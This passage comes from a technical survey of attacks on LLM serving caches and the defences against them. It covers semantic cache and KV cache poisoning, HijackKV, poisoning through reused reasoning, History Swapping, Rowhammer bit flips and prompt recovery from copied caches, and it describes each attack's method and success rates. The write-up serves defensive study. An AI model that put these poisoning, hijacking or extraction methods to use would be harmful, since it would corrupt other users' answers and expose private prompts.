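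vLLM 0.7.2 fixed the predictability by starting the hash chain from a new random value each time the engine runs. Wu, Ying and colleagues estimate that an attacker would then have to spend about $88 million on requests to hit a collision by trial and error. But engines with different starting values compute different keys for the same text, so a group of servers can share state only if the operator gives them all the same secret value.

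SHA-256 avoids this difficulty because nobody can feasibly find collisions even when the starting value is public. vLLM's developers at first hesitated to adopt it because it is slower and uses more memory. The forum user measured under 3 milliseconds of extra time for 50,000 tokens on a laptop processor, and vLLM's documentation gave a figure of about 6 milliseconds. A 7-billion-weight model on an A100 GPU needs 0.045 milliseconds per token, so it takes more than two seconds to process the same text. vLLM offered SHA-256 as an option from version 0.8.3 and later made it the default.

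### Matching by meaning

SHA-256 is secure partly because changing a single letter of the input changes the whole result. A semantic cache can't use it, because it has to recognise two differently worded questions as the same. It converts each question into an embedding, a vector that represents its meaning, and compares a new question $q$ with each stored question $k$. If they are similar enough,

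$$\cos(E(k), E(q)) \ge \tau$$

the service returns the stored answer. GPTCache, the first open-source program of this kind, sets the threshold $\tau$ at 0.8 by default.

*From Similarity to Vulnerability* (2026) describes embeddings as "fuzzy hashes". A useful semantic cache must give similar questions similar embeddings, and an attacker can exploit this. The attacker asks a question that leads the model to give a false answer but has an embedding close to that of a common, innocent question. The service stores the false answer and returns it to whoever asks the innocent question next. In the paper's tests, 86% of attempts to take over a response this way succeeded.

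An attack on a semantic cache has a more direct effect than one on a KV cache, because the model doesn't run and the user receives the attacker's answer word for word. A model that receives the wrong keys and values from a KV cache still generates its own answer, which may be correct.

AWS, Microsoft Azure and Alibaba offer semantic caches to developers. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Cache Poisoning Meets LLM Systems*, tested all three with default settings and without knowing which embedding models the caches used. Their poisoning attack succeeded 82% of the time on AWS, 89% on Azure and 87% on Alibaba. A poisoned entry may not last long, since Alibaba deletes entries after ten seconds by default and a busy cache replaces them quickly. But an attacker can keep sending the question, and even occasional hits could spread misinformation or advertising to many people.

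A defence has to check whether a stored answer is right for the new question, which similarity can't establish. One option is to have a small language model check this before the cache returns the answer. In Wu, Ying and colleagues' tests on GPTCache, this reduced the share of genuine questions that retrieved a poisoned entry from 66% to 27%. It also adds 0.2 to 3 seconds to the response, which removes much of the benefit of caching. GPTCache now includes the check as an option.

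Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2026) propose a much faster check in *Similarity Is Not Validity*. They observe that a poisoned question is usually a rewording of the innocent question plus text that produces the false answer. Their program compares the new question with shortened versions of the stored one. If a shortened version matches better than the full text, and the removed part seems to have influenced the stored answer, the program rejects the match and sends the new question to the model. The second condition keeps the program from rejecting matches because of harmless additions such as "please answer briefly".

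This check blocked between 82.0% and 98.2% of poisoned entries, depending on the type of attack, at a false positive rate of 5%. After a false positive, the service only has to run the model once more than necessary. Because the program computes the shortened versions when it stores a question, the check takes at most 0.11 milliseconds. Attackers who adapted their questions to evade the check seldom got the false answer from the model in the first place. The method assumes the model answers every honest rewording correctly, so it doesn't cover questions the model gets wrong even without an attack.

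### State from a different model

A request can also receive the wrong state even when its text exactly matches the cached text, because two versions of a model compute different state for the same text. An engine's own cache normally accounts for this. But many operators connect their engines to a shared store, and the connecting software creates a new key, often from less information than the engine's cache uses.

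In a 2026 study of provenance in shared KV caches, Song and colleagues audited three such links for vLLM: LMCache, Mooncake and vLLM's own file store. All three built their keys from the tokens and a few general facts, such as the model's name. None included the adapter, the version or precision of the weights, or the customer's salt. SGLang's shared store also left out the cache's number format.

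Suppose the insurer updates its assistant one server at a time. The old servers have filled the store with state for the insurer's instructions and its customers' policies. An updated server looks up the same text under the same model name, finds a match, and uses its new weights to generate an answer from state that the old weights produced. Song and colleagues call this "provenance-blind reuse".

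To measure the damage, they had one server fill the store and another, with a different configuration, read from it. They tested 12 models of between 0.5 and 32 billion weights, and wrong reuse occurred at every size. The accuracy figures below come from classifying reviews as positive or negative, where guessing would be right about half the time:

| What differed between the servers | Accuracy with correct state | Accuracy with the other server's state |
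|---|---|---|
| Adapter, short reviews | 94% | 64% |
| Adapter, long film reviews | 94.5% | 71.5% |
| Weight version, 0.5 billion weights | 89.3% | 75.0% |
| Weight version, 7 billion weights | 94.7% | 90.0% |
| Weight version, 32 billion weights | 95.7% | 94.3% (difference not significant) |
| Number format of the cache (SGLang) | 94.5% to 97.5% | about 47% |

A mismatch in number format made the model useless, and its accuracy on reasoning problems fell to zero. A mismatch in weight precision did far less harm. When a server with 8-bit weights and one with 16-bit weights shared a store of cached state, 34 of 40 answers changed, but accuracy did not fall significantly on any task.

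The losses from adapters and weight versions are close to a worst case. Song and colleagues had trained each pair to give opposite labels to the same review, so that any influence from the wrong state would show. When they paired a published base model with its instruction-tuned version, the wrong state was reused for 18 of 20 prompts, yet accuracy stayed at 94%. Reuse caused harm only when the two models differed on something that the cached text determined. An ordinary update might change few answers, but when an operator updates a model to correct a mistake, old state could bring the mistake back.

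In one experiment, the second server took part of the prompt's state from the store and computed the rest itself. Accuracy fell from 92% to 76% when the state for only 33 of the 220 tokens came from the other model, and stayed at 76% when the state for all 220 did.

How often this happens depends on how the operator distributes requests. An engine checks the shared store only when its own cache has no match. In a test designed to make every request use the shared store, 83.5% received state from the wrong configuration. When each server had already cached the common prompts, the rate was 1.5%. With requests divided evenly among four servers, it was 10%, and always sending each prompt to the same server reduced it almost to zero. None of these figures comes from real traffic, because public traffic records don't include which configuration produced the state.

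A newly started server is the most exposed, because its own cache is empty. When the old version of a model had filled the store, a new server received outdated state for all 100 test requests, and its accuracy was 73% instead of 92%. Operators start new servers during every update and whenever demand rises.

#### Salts that stop at the engine

The missing salt causes a confidentiality problem. vLLM's own cache uses a customer's salt, but the links Song and colleagues audited don't pass it on to the shared store. A request with a different salt, sent to a different server, can therefore still load the customer's state. In a test with 100 candidate prompts, an observer who measured only response times correctly identified 93% of the time which one a customer using a salt had sent. With up to ten candidates, the observer was always right. The method required a list that included the correct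 prompt, and heavy traffic on the store hid the timing signal.

SGLang has solved part of the problem. Unlike version 0.5.8, version 0.5.20 keeps requests with different salts apart in both its own cache and the shared store. It also separates adapters, but it identifies them by name and location, so if an operator replaces an adapter's file with a new one of the same name, the server still loads the old adapter's cached state.

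#### Putting the configuration into the key

Song and colleagues propose a rule that every shared store should follow. For a text $x$ and two configurations $c_1$ and $c_2$,

$$KV(x, c_1) \ne KV(x, c_2) \;\Rightarrow\; \text{Key}(x, c_1) \ne \text{Key}(x, c_2)$$

If two configurations produce different state, they must also produce different cache keys. Customers who are not allowed to share cached state must also have different keys, even if their state is identical.

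Adding the missing information to the key is difficult because two servers may give the same adapter different internal numbers, so a key based on those numbers would prevent legitimate sharing. In vLLM, the part of the engine that looks up state also has more information about the request than the part that stores state, and both must produce the same key. Song and colleagues therefore hash a description of the configuration that means the same thing on every server, and pass it to both parts. For SGLang, they fingerprint the adapter's contents.

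With these keys, no server in the tests loaded state from a different configuration, and servers with the same configuration still shared state. The average time to the first token changed by at most 0.34 milliseconds, less than the normal variation between runs.

The main drawback of keeping separate state for each configuration is the storage it takes. Four configurations need four copies of the state for the same text, and in one test the store grew from 214 to 856 megabytes. If the store has a fixed size and the copies no longer fit, servers have to recompute state more often. In the worst case measured, throughput fell from 42 to 15 requests per second.

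The remedy also covers only the differences someone has thought to list. Song and colleagues built a checker that changes one setting at a time and reports when the state changes but the key doesn't. It found a setting they had deliberately left out of the key, but only because they told it to test that setting. Their tests ran on single machines, so the behaviour of a large fleet is still unmeasured.

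### Passages reused after different text

Exact-prefix reuse works well for a fixed set of instructions at the start of every request, but poorly for applications that look up documents and insert them into the prompt. If one customer's request contains document A followed by B and another's contains C followed by B, the engine must compute the state of B twice, because the text before it differs. Position-independent reuse avoids this by storing the state of B and inserting it wherever B appears. LMCache offers this in a commercial product based on the research system CacheBlend.

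The difficulty is that B's state also depends on the text before it. The first layer's keys and values reflect only each token and its position, but the second layer computes its own from vectors that attention has already mixed:

$$x_i^{(2)} = f\Big(x_i^{(1)}, \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij} v_j^{(1)}\Big), \qquad k_i^{(2)} = W_k^{(2)} x_i^{(2)}, \qquad v_i^{(2)} = W_v^{(2)} x_i^{(2)}$$

The attention sum for each token in document B includes every token in document A, so from the second layer on, B's keys and values contain information from A. If the engine later discards A and keeps B, it removes A's own keys and values, but B's still contain that information.

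*HijackKV* reports that changing the text before a passage altered the passage's keys by about 50% and its values by about 25%. Random changes of 20% were enough to affect the model's output. Engineers had already noticed the effect but regarded it as a loss of quality. On questions that require combining several facts, Llama-3.1-8B answered 73% correctly without reuse and 58% with simple position-independent reuse. CacheBlend, which recomputes a small share of the reused tokens in their new context, raised accuracy to 68%.

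#### What HijackKV showed

*HijackKV* (July 2026) treats the same effect as a security flaw. An attacker sends an ordinary request that puts specially chosen text before a passage other people are likely to use, such as a company's FAQ. The engine stores the passage's state, which the attacker's text has influenced. When another customer's request contains the passage, the engine matches the tokens and inserts the stored state. A filter that examines the customer's prompt cannot detect the attack, because the prompt contains nothing the attacker wrote.

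The researchers tested this on three models with about 8 billion weights, using 200 questions from each of four collections. They report that, on average across these tests, a single attempt changed the model's answer in 94% of cases. The model gave the specific wrong answer the attacker wanted in about 90% of cases.

These rates come from tests that favored the attacker. The contaminated passage made up 30% of the customer's text, and the attacker prepared the request on a copy of the model. When the researchers instead prepared it on Llama-3.1-8B and used it against the larger Llama-3.3-70B, about 75% of answers changed and 37% matched the attacker's choice.

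The tests also assumed that the attacker's state would be in the cache when the victim needed it. A popular passage probably has a legitimate entry already, and a rare one may never come up again, so the researchers consider moderately popular material, such as shared documents and code files, the most realistic target. The attack is also less suited to systems that compute each document's state separately, without any preceding text.

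Recomputing reused tokens weakens the attack but adds overhead. When half of them were recomputed, the attacker's answer still appeared in 39% of cases on average. Recomputing 80% reduced this to between 11.5% and 13%, but it had about 3.5 times the overhead of recomputing 20% and left little of the benefit of reuse. Compressing the cache hardly helped, because compression methods keep the entries that most influence the output, including the contaminated ones.

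#### Whether exact-prefix reuse is safe

*HijackKV* contrasts this with exact-prefix reuse, which it calls secure. The argument starts from the property that makes prefix caching work, that identical opening tokens produce identical state:

$$X_{1:S} = \tilde{X}_{1:S} \;\Rightarrow\; \tilde{K}_{1:S} = K_{1:S}, \quad \tilde{V}_{1:S} = V_{1:S}$$

Here $X$ is the new request, $\tilde{X}$ is the stored request, and $S$ is the length of the match. An attacker who can only send requests then cannot influence the result, because the state depends entirely on the victim's own text.

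The reasoning is sound if the tokens are equal, but most engines check only that the keys are equal. In vLLM 0.6.4, a 30-minute search could produce different tokens with the same key, and an attacker needed no special access to use them. The conclusion was false for that version, even though vLLM reused only exact prefixes. The argument holds with SHA-256, where equal keys are overwhelming evidence of equal tokens, and for SGLang's tree, which compares the tokens themselves.

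The argument also assumes that the same model computed both states. Song and colleagues show that this assumption can fail in shared stores, where the tokens match but the state is still wrong. A stronger hash can't help, because its input doesn't include the information needed to tell the states apart. Exact-prefix reuse is safe if the key covers the whole text and the whole configuration, and if the stored numbers are still the ones the model computed. An attacker or a hardware fault can break the last condition by changing the numbers directly or by redirecting a request to another block.

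Position-independent reuse has no similar fix. In a HijackKV attack, the passage's tokens match, the model is the right one, and the hash works correctly. The key could include the text that preceded the passage, but the engine could then reuse the passage's cached state only after that same text, as in prefix caching.

### Influence from deleted reasoning

Many models now write out intermediate reasoning before they answer. Some experimental systems save the cached state of past reasoning and insert it when a similar question arrives, which is meant to improve answers and reduce computation. These systems may keep only the last part of the reasoning, but its cached state still carries traces of the discarded text, for the same reason that document B carries traces of document A.

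In October 2026, Zhu, Jung and Szyller's *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks via Reused KV Cache of Reasoning* tested whether an attacker could exploit this. Using only the normal chat interface, the attacker leads the model to produce misleading reasoning followed by a harmless-looking response. The system discards the reasoning but stores the response with its cached state. The attacker aims to make the model give a chosen wrong answer, or write code with a chosen fault, when somebody later asks a related question.

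To isolate the effect of the deleted text, the researchers kept the response the same and computed its state twice:

$$\Delta = C_{\text{with reasoning}} - C_{\text{response alone}}$$

Both versions of the state represent the same visible text, so any difference in later answers must come from the deleted reasoning. The state computed after the misleading reasoning produced the attacker's result more often for all three models and on all three sets of tasks. The gap was largest on the programming tasks.

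When the attacker knew the later question exactly, the attack succeeded in 40% to 79% of cases, depending on the model and task. The 79% comes from multiple-choice science questions, where a model sometimes picks the attacker's option even without an attack. The researchers also tested questions the attacker hadn't seen, on a system that retrieved the three most relevant entries from its store. There the attack succeeded in 16% to 46% of cases. They had filled this store with their own poisoned entries, so the rate would probably be lower in a store that held mostly legitimate ones.

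They also ran HijackKV on the same tasks, with limited compute for preparing each attack, and it succeeded in 2% to 68% of cases. The 94% success rate in the original study therefore doesn't hold for every task and compute budget.

A standard detector of malicious prompts flagged only 1% of the stored responses. Each response contained the attacker's chosen answer, but a detector that looks for malicious instructions is unlikely to flag a wrong answer. The researchers tested only this one detector, and only models with 7 to 9 billion weights. They recommend that systems inspect all the text that contributed to a piece of state before storing it, including the reasoning they are about to delete. A system could also recompute the response's state without the earlier reasoning. That would remove the hidden influence, but it would require another prefill and lose any useful information the reasoning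 had left in the state.

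## Changing the cache directly in memory

The attacks in the previous section went through a service's normal interface and relied on the engine to store or fetch the wrong state. An attacker could instead change the stored numbers after the model has computed them, or change the engine's record of where they are. Neither change alters the prompt or the weights, so a prompt filter or a check on the weights would not detect it.

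Two kinds of attacker could do this. One has write access to the cache, for example after breaking into a server, a shared store or the network between machines. The other only rents time on the same hardware and exploits a physical weakness in its memory chips. (Providers also alter a model's state on purpose, as with the safeguards in Claude Fable 5, which a later section covers.)

### Overwriting the cache with different state

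Ganesh, Iyer and Ananthan tested the first kind of attacker in *Whose Narrative is it Anyway?* (2025). Their attacker can read and write the cache while the model is answering, either in storage or as it moves between pieces of hardware, but can't change the prompt or the weights. They asked a model to explain espresso extraction. Partway through the answer, they replaced the most recent part of the model's cache with state the same model had computed for a text on the life cycle of a star. They call this History Swapping.

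The experiments covered 324 configurations on four Qwen 3 models with 4 to 32 billion weights. The swap came 20%, 40% or 60% of the way through the answer and replaced a quarter, half or three quarters of the cache. It applied to all of the model's layers, only the first quarter or only the last quarter.

The answer changed topic in 64 configurations, or about 20%, and in all 64 the swap covered every layer. If the settings were evenly divided, 108 configurations swapped every layer, and about 59% of those changed the topic. Swaps in a quarter of the layers never changed the topic but sometimes caused small faults, such as a numbered list that reached item 8 and then went back to item 6.

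Replacing more of the cache didn't steadily strengthen the effect. In one set of runs on the 8-billion-weight model, replacing a quarter of the cache left the answer on coffee for about 800 tokens before it switched to stars. Replacing half made the model repeat itself until it ran out of tokens. Replacing three quarters changed the topic at once, but the answer still ended with a table of espresso variables. Ganesh and colleagues infer that the model had planned the table early and that the untouched part of the cache preserved the plan.

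All the runs used the same question and the same replacement topic, so the 20% figure may not hold for other texts. History Swapping also requires a high level of access. An intruder with full control of the engine could edit the answer directly, so the attack matters most where an intruder can reach stored or transmitted state but not the output.

### How damage to the keys spreads

Hossain, Saha and colleagues (2025), in *Can Transformer Memory Be Corrupted?*, also assumed write access, but they damaged the cached keys by adding random noise, setting them to zero or rotating them, instead of replacing them with meaningful state. They called the method Malicious Token Injection, although it adds no tokens.

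Their analysis relates the size of the damage to its effect on attention. Suppose an attacker adds a vector $\delta_j$ of length at most $\varepsilon$ to the key $k_j$. The score that a later query $q$ gives this key then changes by

$$\left|\frac{q \cdot (k_j + \delta_j)}{\sqrt{d}} - \frac{q \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}}\right| = \frac{|q \cdot \delta_j|}{\sqrt{d}} \le \frac{\|q\|\,\varepsilon}{\sqrt{d}}$$

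Doubling the corruption therefore doubles the largest possible change in the score. If no score moves by more than $\Delta$, each attention weight changes by a factor of at most $e^{2\Delta}$, which is about 1.22 for $\Delta = 0.1$. The paper extends the bound to the scores of the next token, leaving out constant factors. But its proof doesn't cover how the change passes through the later layers, so the bound is more useful for estimating how damage grows with the corruption than for predicting how large the damage will be.

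The biggest measured loss was on SQuAD, a test of finding answers in a passage, where the score for overlap with the correct answer fell from 77.4 to 7.2. Accuracy at classifying film reviews as positive or negative fell from 91.0% to 69.5%. Both results used noise with a standard deviation of 5.0, although the paper's description of its set-up lists only values from 0.01 to 0.2. For a key of 128 numbers, the noise vector typically has a length of about 57 at a standard deviation of 5.0, compared with 2.3 at 0.2. The results are therefore good evidence that heavy corruption breaks a model, but weak evidence about subtle tampering.

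Mild noise did not affect agents, which work through a task in several steps. This is weak evidence of robustness, because one of the two agents failed every task even without noise. Hossain and colleagues also tried three quick defences, such as periodically clearing part of the cache. They tested these only on corruption too mild to reduce accuracy, so the tests can't show whether the defences work.

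### A single flipped bit

An attacker without write access might still change memory through Rowhammer, a weakness in memory chips. Repeatedly accessing one row of memory cells can flip bits in neighbouring rows, which may belong to another customer's program. In 2025, researchers showed for the first time that Rowhammer works on GPUs with GDDR6, the type of memory in many workstation cards.

In *CacheTrap*, Al Nahian, Almalky and colleagues (2025) studied the effect of flipping one bit in a running request's cache. Their attacker knows the model's architecture but not its weights or training data. They tested five models with 3 to 8 billion weights on three sets of multiple-choice science questions and one task of sorting questions by type. For each possible answer, they found a bit that, when flipped, made the model choose that answer regardless of the question. This worked at least 97%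 of the time in every case, and 100% of the time in most. Without the flip, the model behaved normally.

The models in these tests only had to pick from a short list of options. The study didn't try to make a model write a particular false sentence, which is much harder than pushing it towards one option.

*CacheTrap* also reports a successful physical attack on one GPU model, NVIDIA's RTX A6000. In *BlockJack*, Wang, Boy and colleagues (2026) credit *CacheTrap* only with reproducing an earlier bit-flip benchmark. The evidence in *CacheTrap* supports their narrower description, because the one repeatable flip it documents in detail appears to affect a different bit from the one the attack needs.

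#### Flips in a shared block

A bit flip in a shared prefix block can affect every later request that begins with the same text, whereas a flip in one request's private state affects only that request. Yamamoto and Matsuura (2026), in *Bit-Flip Vulnerability of Shared KV-Cache Blocks in LLM Serving Systems*, simulated flips in shared blocks in software, using vLLM and the model Qwen3-8B.

Flipping one bit of a stored 16-bit number changed the answers to between 20% and 92% of the requests sharing the block, depending on the bit. For 13 of the 16 bits, the answers almost always remained fluent. In one case, "Helium" became "Oxygen" in a text that was otherwise nearly the same. Requests with a different prefix were unaffected in all 120 trials that tested this.

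The damage didn't fade over 100 more requests after the flip. In 240 runs on two models, answers changed at about the same rate throughout, and the engine never evicted the damaged block.

However, a changed answer can still be correct. In a November follow-up, *From Token Changes to Task Failures*, Yamamoto and Matsuura (2026) measured how often a flip turned a correct answer into a wrong one. If this happens at a rate $h$ and $N$ requests read the damaged block, the expected number of spoiled answers is $h \times N$. The table gives their results for one of the bits whose flips leave answers fluent. Its last column applies each rate to 100,000 requests that the model would otherwise answer correctly.

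| Task | Answers that changed | Correct answers that became wrong | Share of changes that did harm | Wrong answers per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python programming | 13% | 0.29% | 2.3% | 290 |
| Short trivia answers | 0.53% | 0.31% | 59% | 310 |
| Multiple-choice reasoning | 64% | 3.8% | 6.0% | 3,800 |

Code written differently usually still works, whereas a different answer to a trivia question is usually wrong. Some changes also happen without any fault. Changing only which requests the engine processed together altered 11% of the programming answers and made 1.5% of the multiple-choice answers wrong.

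Nearly all the harm was on questions the model already sometimes got wrong. These questions made up 11% of the trivia set but accounted for all the harm there. In another test, the shared instructions told the model to refuse medical questions. With 11 of the 30 flips, it refused but then made a medical claim, though only on two of the requests.

The total harm also depends on how long the block stays in use. In records from one large provider, cited in the follow-up, 99% of cached blocks were last reused within 97 seconds, but blocks holding system prompts stayed in use for up to 20 hours. Damage to one of these long-lived blocks could affect many answers, but nobody has yet shown that a physical attack can place a flip in such a shared block.

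### Reading from another customer's block

*BlockJack* (November 2026) leaves the cached numbers intact and changes the table that assigns blocks to requests. With $B$ tokens per block, the engine finds the state for position $p$ of request $u$ in block

$$b = T_u\big[\lfloor p/B \rfloor\big]$$

where $T_u$ is the request's table. If a fault changes an entry in the attacker's table, the model may answer the attacker using a victim's text. If it changes the victim's table, the attacker's text can influence the victim's answer. This makes *BlockJack* a threat to confidentiality as well as integrity.

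Wang and colleagues first simulated the fault in software. On all seven models they tried, which had 1 to 9 billion weights, changing a single entry exposed another user's information. In one example, someone who asked about flu received advice on treating stage 2 lung cancer, which another user had asked about. Some redirections leaked nothing and produced only a refusal or a single word.

The researchers tested whether the attack could make medical advice dangerous, using 248 descriptions of symptoms from real patients' messages. The attacker asked about a mild form of the same complaint, such as chest pain after a heavy meal. The researchers counted the attack as successful when the altered answer recommended less urgent care but still seemed to fit the patient's question. The success rate ranged from 5.2% to 41.1%, depending on the model attacked and on which of five other language models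 judged the answers.

All five judges found such cases for every model but disagreed about how common they were. For Llama-3.2-1B, their estimates ranged from 5.2% to 31.9%. The effect is therefore well supported, but its size is uncertain, particularly without ratings from clinicians.

The physical test used a desktop computer that ran vLLM on its CPU, with the table in ordinary memory. Rowhammer altered an answer in 8 of 10 attempts and exposed information in 3 of 10. Each attempt lasted up to 90 minutes. The researchers paused the engine during the attack and used privileged software to place the table in vulnerable memory, advantages an ordinary tenant wouldn't have. They didn't carry out the full attack on a GPU. On a server that has been running for some time, the attacker may be unable to predict which block belongs to which customer, so the fault could affect a random customer or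 have no useful effect.

### Why ordinary tests can miss the damage

Models often tolerate a cache that contains wrong state. The blog post *KV Cache is More Robust Than You Think in Large Language Models* describes a bug in SGLang that made the engine look for cached state in the wrong places. The model still answered 75% of a set of school mathematics problems correctly, compared with 85% normally.

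The post's author then deliberately replaced random parts of the cache in Qwen2.5-7B, which normally solved 87% of the problems:

| Share of the cache replaced | Accuracy with random noise | Accuracy with zeros | Accuracy with state from unrelated text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2% | 75% | 86% |
| 10% | 2% | 62% | 81% |
| 30% | 2% | 5% | 50% |

The author suggests that attention gives little weight to realistic but irrelevant state, because training has taught the model to focus on what matters, but that it can't discount noise that looks nothing like normal state. This doesn't conflict with *CacheTrap*, which searched for the most damaging bits instead of choosing entries at random.

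A model's tolerance of cache corruption makes faults harder to detect. Each figure in the table comes from 100 problems, so the standard error of the normal score is about 3.4 percentage points. The six-point drop after replacing 10% of the cache with unrelated state could easily be due to chance. The post also cites Anthropic's account of bugs in its serving systems. The company's evaluations had missed a decline in quality that users were reporting.

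A fault in a shared block is even easier to miss, because a test uses the damaged state only if it starts with the same text and runs on the affected server. The spoiled answers also look like ordinary mistakes. In Yamamoto and Matsuura's follow-up, a check for the required format would have caught about half of the spoiled multiple-choice answers and none of those on the other tasks. They conclude that operators should check the cached blocks instead of the answers.

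### What error-correcting memory can stop

Error-correcting code (ECC) memory stores extra bits that let the hardware detect and repair faults. On the workstation GPUs in these studies, it can repair one wrong bit in a small group and detect two, but three or more can go undetected. ECC would correct *CacheTrap*'s single bit flip.

NVIDIA recommends turning ECC on. However, *GPUBreach* (2026), a study of how Rowhammer can give an attacker control of a GPU, reports that ECC can slow these cards by up to 10% and takes up about 6% of their memory. It also reports that two cloud providers left ECC off by default.

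ECC is no longer a complete defence even when it is on. *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) tested four workstation GPU models with ECC off and found 387 places where two bits flipped in the same group and two places where three did. With ECC on, the attack caused an average of one uncorrectable error an hour on an RTX A6000. Each error makes the GPU unusable until someone resets it, which can take up to 20 minutes on a cloud system.

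They also gained administrator rights despite ECC. This is more serious for the cache than a random flip because an attacker who controls the machine could have the read and write access that History Swapping requires. But silent corruption was rare. Yamamoto and Matsuura cite 94 detected errors for every undetected one on the A6000, so an operator would usually notice crashes before altered answers.

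In April 2026, Lin and colleagues began telling NVIDIA, Google, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud division about the attack. NVIDIA issued a security notice on 21 August (The Next Web, *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer*). ECC had prevented the earlier GPU attacks, according to a bulletin from OSG (2026), a research computing consortium.

Large data centres appear less exposed, because many server GPUs use a different type of memory, HBM, and nobody has demonstrated Rowhammer flips on a GPU with HBM. The attacker also needs to run programs on the same GPU as the victim, without hardware partitions between them. A customer who can only send prompts to a commercial model doesn't have that access. On present evidence, the main risk is to services on rented workstation cards that several customers share.

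### Checking blocks and their owners

Because vLLM's cache key doesn't cover a block's stored numbers, Yamamoto and Matsuura added a checksum of those numbers. The engine computes the checksum when it stores a shared block and verifies it each time a new request reuses the block. If the checksum doesn't match, the engine discards the block and recomputes it.

The check caught all 120 flips in testing and raised no false alarms. A flip that happens just after a check can still affect one batch of requests, but the next check finds it, so the damage no longer keeps growing the whole time the block is in the cache. The check doesn't protect the private state of an answer in progress, which History Swapping alters.

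The engine produced 13.80 tokens a second with the check and 13.69 without it, a difference within normal variation. But the test ran one request at a time on a machine whose main processor and GPU share memory. On a server with separate GPU memory, the engine would have to copy each block to the main processor to check it. For Qwen3-8B, the insurer's 2,000 tokens of instructions fill 125 blocks of 2.25 MiB each, or about 281 MiB. A processor that hashes 2 gigabytes a second would need about 150 milliseconds to hash them, more than the 117 milliseconds that prefix caching saved in Addagada's measurement. A faster checksum, or one computed on the GPU, would take less time.

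A checksum wouldn't stop *BlockJack*, because the redirected request reads a block whose contents are intact. The engine must keep an independent record of which blocks belong to which request and check the table against it before each use. Developers of vLLM and Sonar, a related engine, wrote patches that do this. Wang and colleagues found that both patches rejected the corrupted tables they tested and let normal requests through. The check adds some time to every step. Operators can also give each customer a separate engine, but they lose the savings from shared caches and from processing different customers' requests together.

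vLLM's maintainers responded differently to the two reports. In April 2026 they declined the checksum patch because they considered the attack implausible in current deployments. In September they confirmed *BlockJack* as a vulnerability within a week of receiving the report.

### Attacks outside the laboratory

None of these studies reports an attack on a real service. In July 2025, TechSpot's *Nvidia workstation GPUs fall to first-ever GDDR6 Rowhammer bit-flip attack* reported that nobody was actively exploiting the weakness, and the later studies describe only tests on machines the researchers owned or rented. The lack of reports is weak evidence that no attack has happened, because few operators check their cached state and a corrupted answer looks like an ordinary mistake. Still, an attacker must overcome several obstacles at once to alter one answer, and anyone who gains control of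 a server through Rowhammer can steal data or change answers more directly. Accidental corruption is the more immediate problem because the SGLang bug needed only a misconfigured server.

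## Recovering prompts from the cache, and protecting it

An intruder who can read the cache can do harm without changing it, because the original text can be recovered from the stored vectors. A copy of the cache is therefore close to a copy of the conversation. Unlike a customer who times responses to learn what others have sent, the intruder doesn't have to guess the text first.

### Why keys and values still encode the text

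A model computes its KV cache from the text by fixed rules, though the cache looks like noise to a person. In the first layer, a token's value vector depends only on the token and the model's weights. Llama-3-8B has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, each with its own recognisable value vector. The first-layer keys also depend on the token's position, which anyone reading the cache in order already knows.

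From the second layer on, the vectors mix in earlier text, which makes them harder to interpret but doesn't erase the token. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025) proves that in models of this type, two different prompts produce different activations with probability one. One layer's activations at every position therefore determine the whole prompt.

The cache also holds far more data than is needed to identify each token. Picking one token out of 128,000 takes about 17 bits, while Llama-3-8B stores 131,072 bytes, or more than a million bits, for each token. A system can lose or blur much of that data and still leave enough to identify the token.

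### Three attacks on a copied cache

Luo, Shao and colleagues (2025), in *Shadow in the Cache*, tested how much text an attacker can recover in practice. They presented the study at the NDSS security conference in February 2026. Their attacker has the cache and the model's weights, but sees neither the prompt nor the activations. They describe three classes of attack:

- The inversion attack reverses the arithmetic that produced the keys and values.
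- The collision attack compares the stolen state with the state that the attacker's own copy of the model computes for possible texts.
- The injection attack loads the stolen cache into a model and gets the model to repeat what the cache contains.

The tests used 1,000 samples from a public collection of real conversations and seven models with 1 to 8 billion weights. The table gives ROUGE-L scores, which measure how much of the original wording appears in the recovered text in the same order. A score of 1 means complete recovery. The ranges cover the first, middle and last layers, each attacked separately. For the improved collision attack, the attacker first studies how the model's state behaves on known text.

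| Model attacked | Inversion, first layer | Collision | Improved collision | Injection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 1.00 | 0.44–0.56 | 1.00 | 0.69 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.99 | 0.62–0.71 | 0.99 | 0.32 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.00 | 0.46–0.73 | 0.99 | 0.32 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.00 | 0.44–0.83 | 0.99 | 0.45 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.19 | 0.36–0.84 | 0.98–1.00 | 0.29 |
| Fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, using the base model's weights | 0.00 | 0.23–0.63 | 0.12–0.87 | 0.42 |
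| Llama-2-7B, using LLaMA-7B's weights | 0.04 | 0.00–0.01 | 0.02–0.05 | 0.02 |

Inversion recovered text from only two models, and only from the first layer. Most newer models share keys and values among several heads, which leaves vectors too small to reverse. The improved collision attack recovered nearly all the text from all five models whose exact weights the attacker had, and any one of the three layers was enough. For the insurer's 10,000-token request on Llama-3-8B, one layer takes up about 41 MB of the 1.3 GB cache, so an intruder could steal the prompt by copying a fairly small file.

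The injection attack recovers less and needs the cache from every layer. Luo and colleagues argue that it still works after an engine discards some tokens' entries to save memory, because the remaining entries preserve the gist.

The last two rows show how much the attacks depend on the weights. An attacker with the public base model could still read much of a fine-tuned model's cache, particularly from the first layer. With the weights of a different model, the attacks recovered almost nothing. Someone who steals only the cache of a closed commercial model would therefore get little from these three methods. The company that runs the model has both the cache and the weights, as would an intruder with the same access.

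### A medical prompt recovered from a middle layer

Dong, Meng and colleagues (2025), in *Depth Gives a False Sense of Privacy*, recovered prompts from activations instead of the cache. In their most striking example, they recovered a 4,112-token medical prompt from the middle layer of Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The attacker had the model's weights and that layer's activations for the whole prompt.

The paper's abstract calls the prompt "nearly perfectly inverted", which is somewhat generous. The recovered text scored 86.88 out of 100 on F1, a measure that counts both missing and wrong tokens, so roughly one token in eight didn't match. A reader would still learn nearly everything the patient had written, because many errors in such recoveries don't harm the meaning. In a shorter example, "boyfriend" replaced "friend".

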